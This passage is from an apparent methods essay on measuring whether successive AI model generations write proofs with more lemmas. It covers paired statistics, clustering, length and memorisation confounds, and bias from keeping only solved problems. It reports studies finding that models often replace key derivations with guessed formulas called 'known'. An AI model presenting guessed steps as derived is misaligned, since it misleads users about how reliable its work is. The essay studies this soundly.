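As in the earlier renaming test, only the 60 problems on which the models differ (the discordant pairs) count. Both models did the same thing on the other 140, so those problems can't favour either one. If the two models were equally inclined to use lemmas, about 30 of the 60 would favour each model, with a standard deviation of 3.9. The observed 42 is 3.1 standard deviations above 30.

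Those 140 do affect the size of the difference, though. If there were 1,400 of them, McNemar's statistic would still be 9.6, but the difference would be only 24 problems in 1,460, or 1.6 points. So a small p-value doesn't mean the writing changed much.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou give a real example from ProofGrid, though it compares models from different developers rather than different generations. On one set of 200 problems, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and o3 had different outcomes on 38. Gemini was correct on 31 of the 38 and o3 on 7. The margin is 24 problems, as in the example above, but the p-value is about 0.0001 because the split is much more lopsided.

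Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If each model had attempted a different set of 200 problems and the rates had come out the same, the interval would have been about 2 to 22 points. But 200 problems are still too few to detect small changes. If 30% of problems were again discordant, researchers would need about 940 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

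### Several attempts at each problem

A model may use lemmas in one attempt at a problem and not in the next, so a single attempt is a poor measure of how often it uses them. With five attempts per model, researchers would calculate the difference in how often the two models use lemmas on each problem. If the newer model uses them in 4 of its 5 attempts and the older one in 2 of 5, the difference is 0.4. The overall estimate is the average of the 200 differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √200. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends sampling several answers and comparing models question by question.

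The interval should reflect that each set of five attempts comes from a single problem. If each model always structured its proof of a given problem in the same way, the extra attempts would add no information, but a formula that counted 1,000 independent pairs would still shrink the interval from 5–19 points to about 9–15. The library *evalci* (2026) avoids this error by resampling whole problems, with all their attempts, when it estimates uncertainty.

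Related problems, such as ten variants of one olympiad problem, should also count as a cluster, since a model that splits one into lemmas will probably split the others. For three or more generations, researchers can fit one statistical model to all the results, with a term for each cluster. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), this approach matches the usual two-model formula when the problems in every cluster are equally similar to one another. If some clusters contain near-duplicates and others only loosely related problems, the two-model formula is safer.

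Repeated attempts also show how much a model's results vary from run to run. When Guo reran four models on the main sample of 24 papers, between one and five ratings switched between accept and reject. Between the older and newer versions, 15 of 22 ratings switched for Opus and 17 of 24 for Gemini. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar check on 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which repeated runs of the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively. A study of lemmas should include this check, because a difference between generations is hard to interpret without it.

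### What matching leaves uncontrolled

Even with a perfect match on problems, a lemma score can change for reasons other than how the model reasons.

The simplest is length. If the newer model writes longer answers, they have more room for lemmas, and also for compressed claims.

A newer model may also reason for longer before answering. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) applies one labelling scheme to the mathematical reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and a newer model, MiniMax-M2. Accuracy was 86.6% for R1 and 93.9% for M2, but M2's reasoning was three times as long, averaging 431 steps against 139. R1's failed attempts differed from its successful ones in where speculative steps occurred, but M2's did not. This could be a real change in behaviour or a side effect of the extra length, and the models also come from different companies.

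Giving both models the same number of tokens doesn't make the comparison entirely fair. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that when models were forced to keep thinking, their accuracy first rose and then fell. A token limit that suits one model may be too high or too low for another, so it's better to compare the generations at several limits.

Later training can also give a model a particular style of writing proofs. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) built QED-Nano, a small model for olympiad proofs, and used one stage of its training to teach it another model's proof-writing style. If a company added a stage like this between two generations, the newer model's proofs could look quite different even if it searched for them in the same way.

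The newer model usually has more recent training data, so it is more likely to have seen the problems and their published proofs. A model that remembers a proof can reproduce its lemmas without working them out. Guo gave models only the titles of 60 papers from an earlier conference. Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of them and was right all 27 times it named a first author, while Opus 4.6 recognised one.

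Finally, the two generations may differ in how much of their raw reasoning is visible. If the older model shows all of it and the newer one only a summary, the summary could omit admissions of being stuck that are still just as common in the full reasoning. The system behind a product can also change between generations. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that a system like ChatGPT-5.5 Pro "isn't really one model". If one generation writes a single proof and the next writes several and keeps the best, comparing their proofs partly means comparing those two procedures.

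### Why not keep only the problems both models solved

It is tempting to drop every problem that either model failed, since a lemma in a wrong proof may be worthless. But the problems that remain are mostly easy ones. Suppose the 200 problems are half easy and half hard, with these results:

| | Easy problems (100) | Hard problems (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model solves | 90 | 20 |
| Newer model solves | 95 | 60 |
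| Older model uses lemmas | 40% | 50% |
| Newer model uses lemmas | 40% | 80% |

Over all 200 problems, the newer model uses lemmas 15 percentage points more often. If the two models' successes are independent among problems of the same difficulty, both solve about 86 easy problems and 12 hard ones. Restricting the comparison to these problems makes the sample 88% easy and reduces the difference to about 4 points, although neither model's proofs have changed.

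Looking only at correct solutions can also change how each model appears on the hard problems. Suppose the older model makes 100 attempts at hard problems and uses lemmas in half of them. If it succeeds 30% of the time with lemmas and 10% of the time without, 15 of its 20 correct solutions contain lemmas. Its rate of lemma use then appears to be 75% instead of 50%, and this gap widens the more lemmas improve its chance of success.

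*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often solutions replace the key derivation with a shortcut, such as a guessed formula or an incomplete search. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy science and mathematics problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to the hardest problems. On the competition and hardest problems together, the rate rose from 20.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 38.2% for Opus 4.8. Among correct answers, it rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%, so a study restricted to correct answers would have missed most of the increase.

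Restricting the sample to problems that both models solve is reasonable for comparing how they present their solutions. But it can't show what changed on problems that only one of them solves, and it excludes all cases where a model gives up.

### Ways to reduce the confounding

Researchers can adjust for length by counting lemmas per thousand words or by comparing proofs of similar size. Aryal uses the second method for formal proofs. Among proofs with at least 30 steps, those in Mathlib achieve a larger share of the available compression than those by OpenAI's model in every size band, so the model's lower share isn't just a result of its proofs being longer.

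Adjusting for proof length can remove a real difference between models. Suppose the older model writes one lemma in a 300-word proof and the newer one writes three in 900 words. Both have about 3.3 lemmas per thousand words, so the adjusted difference is zero. But the newer proof may be longer because it states and proves two more lemmas. It's best to report the result with and without the adjustment.

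Problems published after both models finished training reduce the risk that a model reproduces a memorized proof. First Proof's second batch of research problems is one possible source. Such problems may be so hard that the older model fails nearly all of them, so a study also needs some new problems of moderate difficulty. Results on one set of problems may also not hold for others. In Guo's study, the gap between the two Opus versions ranged from 14 points on a set of older papers to 68 points on the main sample of new ones.

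A third model can rewrite both proofs in one plain style to test whether they differ only in wording. Guo did this with peer reviews. Other models first rated reviews by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 with the scores removed. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the rater, the acceptance rate was 35 points lower for the Opus 5.5 reviews. After a rewrite that kept every technical point but removed the evaluative wording, the gap was 24 points, so about a third of it came from wording and most of it from content. The rewritten Opus 5.5 reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6.

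Rewriting a proof is riskier than rewriting a review, because the rewriting model might justify a step that the original only called "clear", or turn a paragraph into a lemma. Mathematicians would need to check that each rewritten proof has the same claims and the same gaps as the original. If the newer model's proofs still contain more lemmas after rewriting, headings and phrasing don't explain the difference, but a stylistic habit in how the model divides up an argument still could.

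Researchers can also ask the older model to write proofs in the newer model's form. If its proofs then have as many lemmas as the newer model's but it solves no more problems than before, the lemma score measures something that an instruction can increase without improving the model's ability to solve problems. If it solves more, the form is probably useful.

Ren and colleagues measured how prompting affects a model's use of shortcuts. In the strictest prompt, they told the model to plan its derivation before solving the problem, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and say so if it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. GPT-5.2's shortcut rate fell from 32.7% to 5.7%, but the share of problems it solved with a proper derivation barely changed, from 19.6% to 18.5%. With this prompt, it declined to answer a third of the problems. If a company had trained a new version to follow these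 instructions, that version would have looked far more rigorous without deriving any more answers.

The same prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.7's share of properly derived answers from 41.2% to 33.0%. But on competition mathematics, a milder prompt raised the share from 51.9% to 56.2% across the three models tested. Changing the form therefore sometimes affects how well a model solves problems, and researchers should measure both.

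### Two studies that match AI texts with human ones

Studies that compare AI and human mathematics use similar designs, and their difficulties would also arise between generations.

Ding's comparison is better matched because the AI and human texts concern the same 11 problems. For each problem, Ding paired one AI text with up to five human papers closest to it in length, giving 31 pairs. Statistical classifiers scored each text from its words and phrases. The scores are in standard deviations of the human papers, and the intervals come from resampling whole problems, so they reflect 11 problems rather than 31 independent pairs.

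The AI texts scored 1.01 higher on resolving the problem (95% interval 0.05 to 2.08) and 0.86 higher on connecting fields. They scored 1.18 lower on explaining methods, 0.72 lower on uncertainty and limits, and 1.09 lower on raising further questions. No difference changed direction when Ding left out any one problem.

These results have two weaknesses. Five of the 11 problems have only one human paper, so they have no standard deviation to divide by, and Ding doesn't explain what the calculation uses instead. The AI texts also entered the sample because they reported a result, which probably explains some of the difference on resolving the problem.

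The main analysis also used structured summaries of the AI texts. Ding could obtain complete originals for only five problems. With the originals, all six differences kept their direction, but five of the six intervals included zero. The difference on resolving the problem shrank from 1.01 to 0.05. This check used fewer problems and partly different measures, so it doesn't refute the main result, but it suggests that some of the apparent style of AI mathematics may have come from the summaries. A comparison of generations would have the same weakness if it used published summaries of raw reasoning.

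In *Reasoning is topologically simple*, Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026) compare many more pairs of papers, but the papers in each pair are less closely matched. For each of 135 papers from OpenAI's October release, they had Claude Opus 5.5 choose a human-written paper in the same field from a top journal. They then cut the longer paper in each pair to the same number of sentences as the shorter one.

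The measure tracks which words occur in the same sentence. Suppose one sentence links "odd" with "square", another links "square" with "remainder", and a third links "odd" with "remainder". The three words form a loop, which closes when a sentence uses all three together. The score is the number of sentences each loop stays open, summed over all loops and divided by the average sum for shuffled versions of the text. A low score means the text soon brings together ideas it has linked in pairs.

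The human paper had the lower score in 126 of the 135 pairs, and the medians were 0.583 for the human papers and 0.722 for OpenAI's. Chance does not plausibly explain so lopsided a result. Kapulkin and Kershaw suggest that human papers present a more refined form of reasoning, but acknowledge that they can't rule out writing style. In a separate test, old mathematics books had a median of 0.537 and history books 0.730, so by this measure OpenAI's papers resemble history more than mathematics. Many of OpenAI's papers prove difficult theorems, so the score probably doesn't measure reasoning directly.

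The matching could also have produced some of the difference. Two papers in the same field may prove very different kinds of theorem, and papers in top journals have been through referees and editors. Cutting both to the same length may mean comparing a complete short paper with the introduction of a long one. Model generations are easier to match because both models can attempt the same problem, but cutting their proofs to equal length could again mean comparing a complete proof with the start of a longer one.

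### Studies of successive versions

Ren and colleagues' study is probably the best comparison of successive model generations that bears on these features. They gave ten models from three families the same 289 difficult science and mathematics problems and measured how often each model took shortcuts. Within each family, the same judge, from outside that family, assessed every model.

| Family | Versions, oldest first | Solutions with a shortcut |
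|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

Many of these shortcuts are compressed claims, such as a formula the model calls "known" at the step where it should have derived it. The table therefore suggests that newer models mostly justify their key steps better. The exception is Opus 4.8, which took more shortcuts than Opus 4.7 according to every judge the researchers tried.

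Some steps in the table are too small to interpret. The last GPT step amounts to about six problems out of 289, and the last Gemini step to about four. Ren and colleagues report only overall rates, not how many problems changed in each direction, so a reader can't apply McNemar's test. Treating the versions as separate samples gives an interval of roughly −6 to 10 points for the last GPT step and 8 to 22 for the rise from Opus 4.7 to 4.8. The audit covers 2,577 of 2,890 possible solutions. If the missing ones are mostly for problems that one version found hard, the versions are not being compared on equally difficult problems.

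The judges are another weakness. The panel that Ren and colleagues used for their main results missed 39% of expert-confirmed shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of sound solutions. They compared model versions using single judges instead, and they don't give error rates for each version. A ten-point fall could therefore partly reflect shortcuts that had become harder to spot. The problems also have final answers, so the result may not apply to proofs.

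*The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models* (2025) compares OpenAI's o1-mini with its successor, o3-mini, on olympiad-level problems. At its medium setting, o3-mini was more accurate than o1-mini but didn't reason for longer, so longer reasoning can't explain the improvement. The study measures the length of the reasoning, not its structure, so it doesn't show what changed in the reasoning.

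Kapulkin and Kershaw also scored the raw reasoning of 48 models on 30 competition problems. In 69% of 196 pairs of models from the same company, the stronger model had the lower score. This is closer to a comparison of generations, although the stronger model isn't always the newer one. They scored only the first 100 sentences of each attempt and dropped shorter attempts. If a model solved easy problems in fewer than 100 sentences, those attempts were excluded, so the two models in a pair might have been scored on different problems.

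The most relevant evidence on lemmas comes from Jenne and colleagues, who gave each new model the conjectures that the previous one had left unresolved. The median unresolved attempt contained 6 proved statements in the first round, 5 in the second and 8 in the third. Neither this count nor the length of the attempt predicted whether the next model would succeed. More lemmas in a newer model's failed attempts are therefore not in themselves a sign that it came closer to a proof.

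Two versions are also too few to establish a trend. *The Moving Target* (2026) made 40 comparisons between successive generations of open models on tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed by an average of 8 points, and nearly half the changes were declines. A researcher who compared only Opus 4.7 with 4.8 would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming more common, but stopping at 4.7 would have led to the opposite conclusion.

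### The strongest claim each design allows

Each row below assumes that the newer model has the higher lemma score and that the researchers have done everything in the rows above it.

| What the researchers did | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Scored proofs of different problems | These two collections of proofs differ |
| Used the same problems, with blind labels and a judge validated on both models | The writing changed |
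| Used new problems and several budgets, and reported results with and without length adjustment | The writing changed, and memory, budget or length alone is an unlikely explanation |
| Rewrote both sets of proofs in one style | The way the arguments are divided up changed, not just their wording |
| Deleted lemmas, and gave them to a fresh solver | The newer model's lemmas contribute more to its proofs |
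| Stopped both models from splitting problems while they worked | The reasoning changed |

Asking the older model to write in the newer model's form helps interpret any of these results, because it shows how much of the difference between the two models' proofs an instruction can produce.

The last row requires comparing how much the same restriction lowers each model's success rate. For example, a ban on splitting problems into lemmas might lower the newer model's rate from 60% to 40% (20 points) and the older model's from 45% to 40% (5 points). If an equally awkward rule that still allows lemmas lowers both rates by about the same amount, the newer model's extra 15-point drop under the ban is good evidence that it relies more on lemmas to find its proofs. If the ban instead lowered both rates by 5 points, the newer model's additional lemmas would probably be presentation or imitation, however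 many more the judge had counted.
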